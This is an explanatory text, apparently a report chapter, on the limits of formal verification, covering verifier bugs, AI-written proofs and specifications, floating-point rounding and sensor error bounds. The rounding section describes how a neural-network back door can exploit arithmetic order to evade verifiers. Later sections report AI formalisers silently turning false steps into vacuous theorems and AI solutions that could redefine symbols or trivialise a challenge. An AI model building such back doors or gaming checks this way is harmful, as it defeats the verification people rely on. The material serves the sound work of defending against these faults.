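The tools in the trusted computing base can have bugs too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes tests of a verified implementation of zlib, a common compression format. Random inputs triggered a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the software every compiled Lean program needs to run, and the proof did not cover it.

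A verifier can raise a false alarm or miss a real error. Missed errors are harder to notice because people investigate alarms, while a missed error looks like a successful verification. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii looked for missed errors in Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisation changes what a function does. They generated random functions, altered each one slightly and kept the pairs that gave different results when run. Alive2 would have been wrong to accept any of these pairs. They found hardly any missed errors, but they suspect that some may remain in language features that their tests did not exercise.

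Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, reports that people were still finding serious bugs early in 2026 in the two main model checkers for TLA+, a language for modelling systems of many interacting parts. Konnov's remedy is to generate random specifications, run both checkers on each and compare the results. This can miss an error that both checkers share.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

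In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that testing is no longer a sufficient defence.

Someone would normally have to write a specification for each library, but Anthropic avoided most of that work by using the libraries' fuzz tests. A fuzz test has a short program, called a harness, that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. A fuzzer runs the harness on huge numbers of random inputs and looks for crashes. The harness thus already specifies that no input should crash the library. Claude had to prove this for every possible input, including those a fuzzer would never try.

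According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses. Each theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq accepted the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they run to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

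The theorems hold under stated conditions:

- The program runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
- It has a single thread, so nothing else changes its data while it runs.
- It contains all the code it needs, and loads no shared libraries when it starts.

Most servers and phones have x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the code that was verified. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem covers only the patched version, and anyone still running the old version has the bug. The model also leaves out hardware faults that corrupt a correct program.

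The property is fairly weak, because a decompression library that always returned an empty file would never crash and so would satisfy it. For the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude proved the much stronger property that the code follows the published format.

Two other teams soon verified code for more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire x86 program running under Linux. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of Signal's own published, unmodified library code as compiled for ARM. These properties include authentication and the secrecy of past messages after a key has leaked.

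All three projects reason about machine code, so they don't have to trust the compiler. Csmith's results show why that is worth doing. The rest of the trusted computing base can still be large. Besides 6.5 million lines that nobody needs to read, the Signal proofs have about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that a person must read. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours.

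In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. When proofs took years, a researcher's reputation gave readers some assurance that the theorem was not trivial. AI has made proofs so easy to produce that reputation no longer gives this assurance. The libcrux status table named the properties and was wrong, which suggests that naming them won't be enough by itself.

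### Checking a model of Raft against the real code

The machine-code proofs assume a single thread, so they do not cover systems in which several computers run at once and exchange messages. Engineers usually verify a simplified model of such a system instead, and the model may not match the program.

Raft is a protocol that keeps identical copies of a log on several computers. Researchers proved it correct years ago, but testers at the company Antithesis found bugs in every major implementation they tried. These implementations differed from the proven protocol because programmers had redesigned parts of it for speed, or added features that the original proof did not cover.

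Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes an attempt to model the implementations themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 read the source code of two widely used Raft libraries, by etcd and HashiCorp, and wrote a TLA+ model of each. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then checked the models against the programs by trace validation, which works as follows:

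1. Run the real program under difficult conditions and record what it does, step by step.
2. Check whether the model could have taken the same steps in the same order.
3. If it could not, decide whether the model or the program is wrong, fix it and start again.

Meanwhile the team tried to prove the models safe, and the failed attempts exposed more bugs in the code and gaps in the models. The team stopped once the proofs succeeded and the models allowed every recorded run. One of the final theorems is that Raft never has two leaders in the same term. The theorems cover only the modeled features of the libraries, with the team's fixes and workarounds applied.

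The proof covers every behaviour of the model, but only tests check that the program matches the model. A rare sequence of events that never occurred in a test run could still make the program behave in a way the model does not allow. Recording runs in production helps because real use produces cases that testers don't think of. Couvrat (2026), in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production*, describes a system at the monitoring company Datadog that continuously compares live behaviour with TLA+ specifications. The system revealed a subtle bug that conventional tests had missed.

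Andrews and Zhang (2026) use the same idea on a smaller scale in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, has no precise written definition. AI agents translate its functions into Lean line by line, then run each translation and the original on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tries to prove anything. So far, 4,071 of the translated functions have also passed review by a second agent. The work has produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

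### Neural networks and rounding

In neural networks, the mismatch between model and program can come from rounding. Verifiers typically prove a statement about real numbers, for instance that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result.

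Single precision, a common format, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. Consider the sum

u = 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000.

In real arithmetic, u is 1. A computer that adds from left to right gets 0, because it rounds the first step back to 100,000,000, while one that subtracts first gets 1.

An attacker can build a back door out of this. Let T be a signal inside the network that is positive only when the camera sees a certain sticker, and let K be larger than T can ever be. A standard type of artificial neuron can compute

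max(0, T − K·u).

If u is 1, the result is always 0 and the sticker has no effect. If u is 0, the result is T, and the rest of the network can use it to change the answer. A proof over the real numbers correctly shows that the sticker has no effect, but on some computers the sticker can change the answer.

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by computing an interval for each quantity and rounding its ends outwards, so that it is certain to contain the true value. The deployed network's result can still fall outside that interval because the network rounds too. For example, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the true value, but the deployed network may compute 0.

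In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical soundness that verifiers guarantee from practical soundness, which requires the bounds to hold also for the numbers that the deployed network computes. They prove that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They then built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. They argue that practical soundness also takes much more computation to establish, because the order of additions can vary between machines and even between runs on the same machine.

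They designed these networks to deceive, so the results do not show how often an ordinary network loses its certificate through rounding. For ordinary networks a standard estimate helps. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (the sum of their absolute values).

For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the estimated rounding error is 0.006. Rounding cannot change the certified answer if its lead over the other answers is much larger than the error accumulated over all layers. For the three numbers in u, the estimate is about 24, far more than the 1 that the network depends on. A verifier that allowed for this error would reject the network with the back door, but also some harmless networks. Another option is to fix the order and precision of every operation and verify exactly that computation, but the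 certificate then applies to only one configuration of hardware and software.

The back door does not affect a guard that assumes nothing about the AI component. But the guard rounds its arithmetic, while the braking proof treats speed and distance as real numbers. At 27 m, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about two thousandths of a millimetre apart, so adding a centimetre to the threshold would cover the rounding error in this short formula many times over.

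## Checking a specification, including one written by AI

A proof connects formal statements to other formal statements. It cannot show that a specification matches what an engineer wants from a guard, because that is an idea in the engineer's head. The engineer could write the idea down in logic and prove that the specification implies it, but the new text would be another specification, and somebody would have to judge whether it was right. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, adds that the purpose of most software is in the world outside it, so a better programming language would not remove the problem.

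People can still check a specification for particular kinds of error. Some checks use only the formal text and find internal faults such as contradictions. Others compare the text with a separate expression of the same intention, such as a worked example or a version somebody else wrote.

### Contradictions and vacuous conditions

A consistency check looks for one situation in which all the axioms and conditions hold. For the braking guard, one such situation is a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, with brakes that deliver 8 m/s². The check would expose the three contradictory axioms about wet roads, but not an axiom that is false but consistent with the others.

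Consistent axioms can still support a vacuous theorem. Suppose two engineers each add a condition to the braking theorem. One measures distance from the car and requires that it has not passed the obstacle, d ≥ 0. The other measures position from the obstacle, so that an approaching car has a negative position, and requires at least a metre of room, d ≤ −1. The theorem becomes:

If d ≥ 0 and d ≤ −1 at the start, the car never hits the obstacle.

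No number meets both conditions, so the theorem covers no cars. A proof checker will still accept the theorem, which is true of every guard, including one that never brakes. A vacuity check uses the prover to try to derive a contradiction from the conditions alone. Here that takes one step, because 0 ≤ d ≤ −1 implies 0 ≤ −1.

A theorem can also be empty because its conclusion is true of any behaviour. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks for both faults in contracts that language models wrote for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A contract is a specification made up of a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. Of 7,081 contracts whose proofs Verus accepted, the check found 104 (about 1.5%) with an impossible precondition or an empty postcondition.

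Most bad contracts therefore have a flaw other than vacuity. With the conditions d ≥ 0 and v = 0, for example, the braking theorem would pass the vacuity check but cover only stationary cars.

### Mutation

In a mutation check, an engineer deliberately changes the program and tries the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, either the change was harmless or the specification is too weak to forbid it. The table shows the results of four changes to the braking guard, with the proper starting condition, d ≥ v²/(2b), in the middle column and the impossible one in the right-hand column.

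| Change to the guard | Proper condition | Impossible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves vε out of the threshold | proof fails | proof succeeds |
| Never brakes | proof fails | proof succeeds |
| Adds 1 m to the threshold | proof succeeds | proof succeeds |
| Brakes at every cycle | proof succeeds | proof succeeds |

The right-hand column shows that the vacuous theorem is inadequate, because a guard that never brakes passes it. The parked-car theorem would fail the same test. With the proper condition, two changes survive. The extra metre is harmless, but the guard that always brakes survives because the specification lacks a liveness property. Somebody has to look at each surviving change and decide whether it is harmless or reveals a gap.

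Mutation cannot find an error that the program and the model share. The proof would fail if the guard's code used b = 9 and the model used 8, but if both use 8 and the real value on the road is 4, the table does not change.

### Known good and bad cases

A specification divides behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, so one can try it on cases where the right answer is known. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, extended Verus so that specifications compile into ordinary code and can run on examples. They illustrate the method with a program that must find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the leftmost 20 is at position 1. Four different mistakes need four kinds of case to expose them:

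| Mistake in the specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | The list above, a valid input, fails |
| Checks the length of the list but not its order | The unsorted list 3, 2, 3 passes |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | A search for 24 has no acceptable answer |
| Accepts any position that holds the number | Position 3 passes as an answer for 20 |

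The two mistakes that let bad cases pass are the dangerous ones, because a wrong program could then have a valid proof. The other two would make a correct program fail verification or leave some valid inputs outside the guarantee.

The number of errors that such test cases miss depends on who chose them. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors write inputs to break one another's solutions. These inputs exposed errors that the official tests had missed. Wang and colleagues measured the coverage of their own cases by altering contracts instead of programs. They made 943 altered contracts, each with a known difference from the correct one, and their cases exposed 82% of them. In 415 of these contracts the postcondition was weakened, which might let a wrong program through, and the cases exposed 334 of those, or 80%. One altered precondition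 escaped detection although it wrongly allowed empty lists, because every invalid input in the collection also broke some other rule and was still rejected.

Cases are especially useful for checking a guard because they can come from measurements on the road. If a test driver brakes from 20 m/s on a wet surface and needs 50 m to stop, that single measurement contradicts the 25 m stopping distance in the model. A check that works only on the formal text could not have found this error.

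### Expected consequences and second versions

An engineer can also list facts that ought to follow from a specification and try to prove them. For instance, a car 100 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s should be free to continue, and trying to prove this would fail if the specification allowed constant braking. In a code example from Wang and colleagues, a function should return a shortest list from a collection, but its contract requires only that the result be as short as the shortest list. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract permits the answer [9]. Trying to prove that the answer comes from the collection would reveal the omission. However, a person who forgets a requirement while writing the specification may forget it again while listing consequences.

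Two people can formalise a requirement separately and use a prover to check whether each version implies the other. This can expose an omission, because the second person may not forget the same thing as the first. If one engineer writes the guard's test as d ≥ vε + v²/(2b) and another writes 2b(d − vε) ≥ v², the two are equivalent for positive b. If the second engineer forgot vε, the first version would imply the second, but the second would not imply the first, so the failed half of the proof would show which version is weaker.

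These comparisons are often inconclusive. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared 183 pairs of formal statements that language models had written for the same mathematical sentences. Provers showed that 113 pairs were equivalent and ran out of attempts on the other 70, which may or may not differ in meaning.

The specification used as the standard may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues screened the 762 reference contracts in their benchmark, reviewed 61 suspicious ones and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had failed to match it were provably equivalent to the repaired version.

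Agreement between two versions is weak evidence that either is correct if both writers share a misconception. Two engineers who both assume dry roads will both write b = 8. Different language models tend to make the same errors, so they are a doubtful source of second opinions.

### Expert review

An expert who knows what the system is for can compare the specification with that purpose, but experts do not always agree. Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers independently judge 59 formal statements, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of them. In one case, the formal statement left out a property because the object's type already guaranteed it. Two reviewers counted this as an omission and one did not.

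Reviewers also need context. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, stress that the meaning of a mathematical statement depends on the surrounding text and on unwritten conventions, such as whether 0 is a natural number. A reviewer who reads the statement alone may approve a wrong formal version of it.

Language models review specifications much faster than people, but the one Agarwal and colleagues used as a judge missed 26% of the errors found by running the specifications. Model review is better used to supplement executable cases than to replace them.

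### AI-written planning problems

Language models now write many specifications. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in their survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct.

The figures are two models' scores in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. Each model received an English description of a starting situation and a goal, such as rearranging towers of blocks, and had to write both in PDDL, a language that planning programs can read. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, and a planner could find a plan in 94.4%, but most of those plans would have solved a different problem from the one described.

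The researchers used an equivalence check to decide whether a translation was correct. Their program turns the translation and the reference into graphs of objects and facts, adds any unstated facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match. They proved that this check gives the right answer for their three kinds of planning problem.

Part of the low score came from a notation mistake. The models often declared types for objects, as many published PDDL examples do, although the version they were given had no types. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. *Planetarium* is therefore poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026, though it does show that valid syntax says little about correctness.

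*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tried twenty models on a sample of the same problems, and most still struggled. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. All scored between 92% and 96%, but the task was easier because the models had to translate only the goal, not the starting situation. Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the available objects and actions, and the right response was to report this. Each model instead wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. In a guard, that mistake would produce a rule that looks complete but does not mean what was requested.

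Both benchmarks supplied the planner's world model, which describes what each action requires and changes. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder test in which the AI must also work out that description. Balyo and colleagues still consider human experts necessary for this task.

### AI-written specifications for code

Fuzz tests supplied the specifications for Anthropic's 123 libraries. Without such tests, a model may have to write the specification, and results vary widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the 581 tasks in *Verus-SpecGym*. Other leading models scored 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could write a correct program for.

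Wang and colleagues studied older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Of the contracts whose proofs Verus accepted, 42.3% passed the vacuity check, all the known cases and the comparison with the reference. The share of correct contracts may be higher, because more than half of the flagged contracts were flagged only because a proof that they were equivalent to the reference failed. About 24% of all contracts with accepted proofs had definite evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample. If the references were right, between 42% and 76% of the contracts were correct.

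The same data show why the number of accepted proofs is a bad target. With GPT-4o, a system called AutoVerus produced more accepted contracts than another called StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%). But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that any output would satisfy, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. A loose contract is easier to prove, so a developer who rewards accepted proofs may get more loose contracts.

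Models write worse specifications when the program is wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for C programs that did not meet their requirements. A faithful specification should make verification of such a program fail. Verification often did fail, but frequently because the specification was wrong or too complex for the checker. Only about a quarter of each model's specifications were correct. GPT-5.5 was much better than the other models at writing valid syntax but only slightly better at capturing the requirement.

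A specification may also omit a detail that matters. *SWE-Proof* (2026) asks models to fix reported problems in real software and prove the fix correct. In one episode, a function had to return a particular text when a number was too large. The specification required some fallback text but didn't state which, so a program that returned the wrong text would also have had a valid proof. In 81 of 500 episodes, all three judges rejected the specification for this kind of unfaithfulness and found nothing else wrong.

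Models of whole systems have a similar problem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude to model etcd's version of Raft, it essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with etcd's code. On the researchers' benchmark, leading AI models scored near 100% for syntax but around 46% for conformance to the real code. A direct remedy is to compare the system model with recorded runs, as Antithesis did with its own Raft models.

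### Mathematical statements

Mathematics is a useful second test because its statements are short and precise, and many experts can read them. AI systems also produce large amounts of formal mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns packing spheres. Claude wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

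Zhang and colleagues had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, but two language-model judges rated only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real errors. Giving the agent Lean's error messages had helped it produce more valid statements, but nearly half of the additional valid statements did not match the originals.

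Newer models are much better. One of the judges accepted 83% of the statements from GPT-6 Astra and from Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 valid statements it had rejected. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, which weakens this result a little. In earlier audits, people disagreed with about 4% of the judges' acceptances. An error rate of a few per cent would fit all these figures, at least for textbook sentences, but software requirements are usually longer and vaguer.

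Some wrong statements are harmless because they are false, and nobody can prove them. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum (on the number line, a closed interval is such a set):

- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point.
- Another version omits this requirement. It is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so an attempt to prove it would fail.
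- The last version swaps two phrases. Instead of one point x whose value is at least as large as every other, it asks, for every point y, for some x whose value is at least as large as that of y. One can always choose x = y.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The swapped version has a trivial proof, so only a check of the statement itself would expose the error. A mutation check works here because the proof still succeeds after one deletes the assumption that the function is continuous.

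A formaliser can also turn a false claim into a true one, which *FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) calls silent correction. The researchers altered correct steps in mathematical arguments and gave them to eight AI systems to formalise. One altered step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system, Kimina, wrote the step with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became a vacuous theorem that Lean would accept. Among the systems trained specially for formalisation, those that formalised correct steps best were also the most likely to hide errors this way. Anyone using them to check an argument might be told that a wrong step was correct.

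In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it did.

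### How mathematicians check the statement

Mathematicians first read the final theorem and every definition it depends on, and rely on the proof checker for the intermediate statements. In the project on Fermat's Last Theorem, people at Anthropic wrote only the one-line goal, and Claude agents wrote all the intermediate statements.

Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Xena shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers that does not exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. An expert would notice this quickly, but there can be far more to read when a theorem needs new definitions. Human experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines outside it. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all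 the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If a mistaken definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would have been false. This reasoning is weaker against a mistake that makes the list too long, because a longer list is easier to prove complete.

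Once people trust a statement, they need to be sure that an AI system has proved that statement and not a similar one. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, urged Lean users to adopt a tool made for this purpose by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, it works as follows:

1. A person writes a challenge file containing the theorem and its definitions, with the proof left blank.
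2. The AI system supplies a solution file containing the same theorem with a proof.
3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which stops the AI-written code from tampering with the rest of the computer.
4. It checks that everything the theorem's statement refers to is the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, goes through the proof again. A separately written kernel can repeat the check in case Lean's has a bug.

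Comparing the text of the two theorems would not be enough, because identical text can mean different things in different files (Böving, Rute and Wieser, 2025). For instance, a solution could redefine the power sign and then prove an easy theorem that looked exactly like Fermat's.

Engineers could divide the work on a guard in the same way, writing the braking theorem themselves and leaving the proof to an AI system. Comparator would then reject a solution in which the AI had added the condition d ≤ −1. It would accept that condition if an engineer had put it in the challenge file, because it doesn't check whether the challenge is correct. On the Lean developers' public leaderboard for AI systems, reviewers therefore examine each new problem before it is added, and Comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

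Some challenges also leave part of the statement blank. For example, a challenge might ask an AI system to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, by filling in "true" or "false" for X and proving "the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to X". The system could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis", which would make the proof trivial. Comparator would accept it, so Lean's documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution supplies part of the statement.

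## Sensor faults and how much error a proof can absorb

Even with the right specification, the proof about the guard's code covers only the distance reading, r. The world model therefore needs an assumption that connects r to the true distance, d. The usual one is an error bound, Δ:

|r − d| ≤ Δ

In Parnas and Madey's four-variable model, the bound on sensor error belongs to the relation IN. The bound lets us turn a theorem about readings into one about actual distances, but the result holds only while the sensor's error stays within the bound.

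### A reading that is 5 m too long

Suppose the sensor always adds 5 m. When the car is 22 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the guard reads 27 m and permits another cycle. A tenth of a second later the car is at 20 m, the guard reads 25 m and the car brakes. It needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) = √80 ≈ 8.9 m/s,

or about 32 km/h.

The remedy is to subtract the largest possible error from the reading before testing it:

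r − Δ ≥ vε + v²/(2b)

With Δ = 5 m, the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 27 m to 32 m. If the error never exceeds 5 m, a reading of 32 m means the true distance is at least 27 m, so the old proof applies unchanged.

The speed reading needs the same treatment. If it may be 1 m/s too low, the guard must use 21 m/s in its calculation whenever the sensor reads 20. The threshold rises again, to about 34.7 m. A 5% speed error adds 2.7 m because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

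Even when the sensor is accurate, a car with a 5 m margin always stops at least 5 m from the obstacle, so it could not park close to a garage wall. If the sensor reads 5 m short, the car stops at least 10 m away. Engineers could reduce these distances by using a smaller Δ at short range, if the sensor is more accurate there.

### Safety in every state that fits the reading

Subtracting Δ is one case of a general method. A reading and its error bound leave a set of possible states, and the guard permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. For the car, the worst state is the shortest possible distance combined with the highest possible speed. Other systems have no single worst state. If a robot cannot tell whether a person is on its left or its right, moving in either direction is unsafe in one of the two cases, so the guard permits only standing still.

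Control engineers often express safety with a barrier function h(x), which is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The guard must keep h from falling too fast as it approaches zero. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to inaccurate measurements. In slightly simplified notation, their guard may take an action u if

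A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − Δ(K₁ + K₂‖u‖ + K₃) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x̂ is the estimated state, and Δ is the largest possible distance between it and the true state.
- A(x̂) is the rate at which h would change without any control, and B(x̂)u is the change that the action adds.
- α(h) is the fastest rate at which h may fall. It is zero when h is zero, so at the edge of danger h may not fall at all.
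- K₁, K₂ and K₃ limit how much A, B and α(h) can change when the state changes by one unit.
- ‖u‖ is the size of the action.

Without the term in Δ, this is the ordinary condition for a system whose state is known exactly. Moving from the estimated state to the true one changes A by at most K₁Δ, Bu by at most K₂‖u‖Δ, and α(h) by at most K₃Δ. If an action still passes after the guard subtracts all three amounts, it also meets the ordinary condition in the true state.

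Suppose the guard can set a vehicle's speed instantly, h is the vehicle's distance from a wall, and α(h) = 0.8h. The ordinary condition limits the speed to 0.8 times the estimated distance, which is 20 m/s at 25 m. Here A is zero and B is constant, so K₁ and K₂ are zero, and K₃ is 0.8. With Δ = 5 m, the robust condition limits the speed to 0.8 × (25 − 5) = 16 m/s, a fifth less than the ordinary condition allows.

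In more complicated systems, a large Δ may leave no action that meets the condition. Engineers often deal with this by letting the controller violate the condition at a heavy penalty, so that it always has an available action. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this version may not keep the system safe.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway that estimated its position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 images. An ordinary barrier-function controller let the Segway leave the safe region. The robust controller, which assumed an estimation error of at most Δ = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in that run was 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover it.

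### Seven kinds of sensor fault

A margin works better against some faults than others. The table applies a 5 m margin to a car at 20 m/s.

| Fault | Example | Does a 5 m margin cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scatter by up to 0.5 m | Yes |
| Constant bias | Every reading is 5 m too long | Yes, but only just |
| Drift | The error grows by 10 cm a week | For 50 weeks |
| Delay | Readings arrive 0.25 s late | Yes, up to 20 m/s |
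| Frozen value | The reading stays at 60 m | No |
| Dropout | No reading arrives | It depends on the guard's rule for missing readings |
| Misclassification | Camera software takes a pedestrian for a shadow | No |

Noise is harmless here only because its size is limited, but the normal distribution, the most common model of noise, has no limit. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 m, a reading is more than 5 m too long about once in 3.5 million readings, or once in about 97 hours of driving at ten readings a second. The proof assumes that this never happens, although one stray reading usually does little harm because the guard gets another after the car has travelled 2 m.

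When a reading is missing, the guard should brake because, by the theorem, the car still has room to stop. Software that repeats the last reading turns a dropout into a frozen value. Some range sensors return their maximum range when they receive no echo, and the guard would treat that reading as a clear road.

A sensor frozen at 60 m lets the car hit the obstacle at full speed, because the reading stays above the threshold of 32 m. A margin of more than 33 m would stop this car, but not one whose sensor froze at 100 m. A margin that covered every possible frozen value would never let the car drive at 20 m/s, so the guard has to detect this fault in some other way.

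### Comparing readings with the expected motion

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) deals with controllers that have sensor readings but never the true values. Before the system runs, engineers prove that the controller is safe for every true value within the error bound Δ of the reading. While it runs, a monitor checks that at least one true value within Δ could explain the readings, given how the system should move. If none could, a fallback controller takes over. The theorem prover KeYmaera X helps derive the monitor from the model and prove that the system remains safe while the monitor's condition holds.

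The simplest monitor compares each reading with the previous one. At 20 m/s the distance should fall by 2 m per cycle. With Δ = 5 m, the change between two readings may differ from this expected fall by up to 10 m, because one reading may be 5 m too long and the next 5 m too short. A frozen sensor shows no change, which is only 2 m off per cycle, so it passes the test every time. Mitsch and Platzer prove that over n steps the true value can stray from the prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), which is 60 m after five cycles.

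Their better monitor keeps a running range of possible true values. Suppose the sensor freezes at 60 m:

1. At that moment, the true distance is between 55 and 65 m.
2. After n cycles, the car's motion puts it between 55 − 2n and 65 − 2n.
3. The frozen reading still puts it between 55 and 65.
4. After six cycles, the motion gives at most 53 m and the reading at least 55 m. No distance fits both, so the monitor raises an alarm.

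The car has travelled 12 m by then. If the sensor was accurate when it froze, the car is 48 m from the obstacle and can stop easily. If the sensor had frozen at 32 m instead, the car would be 20 m away at the alarm and would hit the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. The threshold would have to be 42 m to cover late freezes as well.

This monitor misses some faults. If every reading is 20 m too long, the readings still fall by 2 m per cycle, so a constant bias looks like normal driving. A frozen reading also looks normal if the obstacle is another car moving at the same speed. Mitsch and Platzer assume in their safety theorems that sensor error stays within Δ, and they rely on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to keep it there.

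### Why learned perception is harder to bound

Many cars estimate distance with a camera and a neural network. The lack of a formal definition of a pedestrian is a problem here too. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes defining each type of road user as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Nobody can list the right answer for every image either, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

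An error bound avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require defining a pedestrian. It only requires comparing estimated distances with true ones, which people can measure on a test track. But the bound must hold for every image the car will encounter, and test results give only an average. Suppose 100 of 100,000 test images show people pushing bicycles. A network that misses all 100 and gets everything else right scores 99.9%. Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning research tends to study average error, although a safety guarantee needs a bound on the error at each point.

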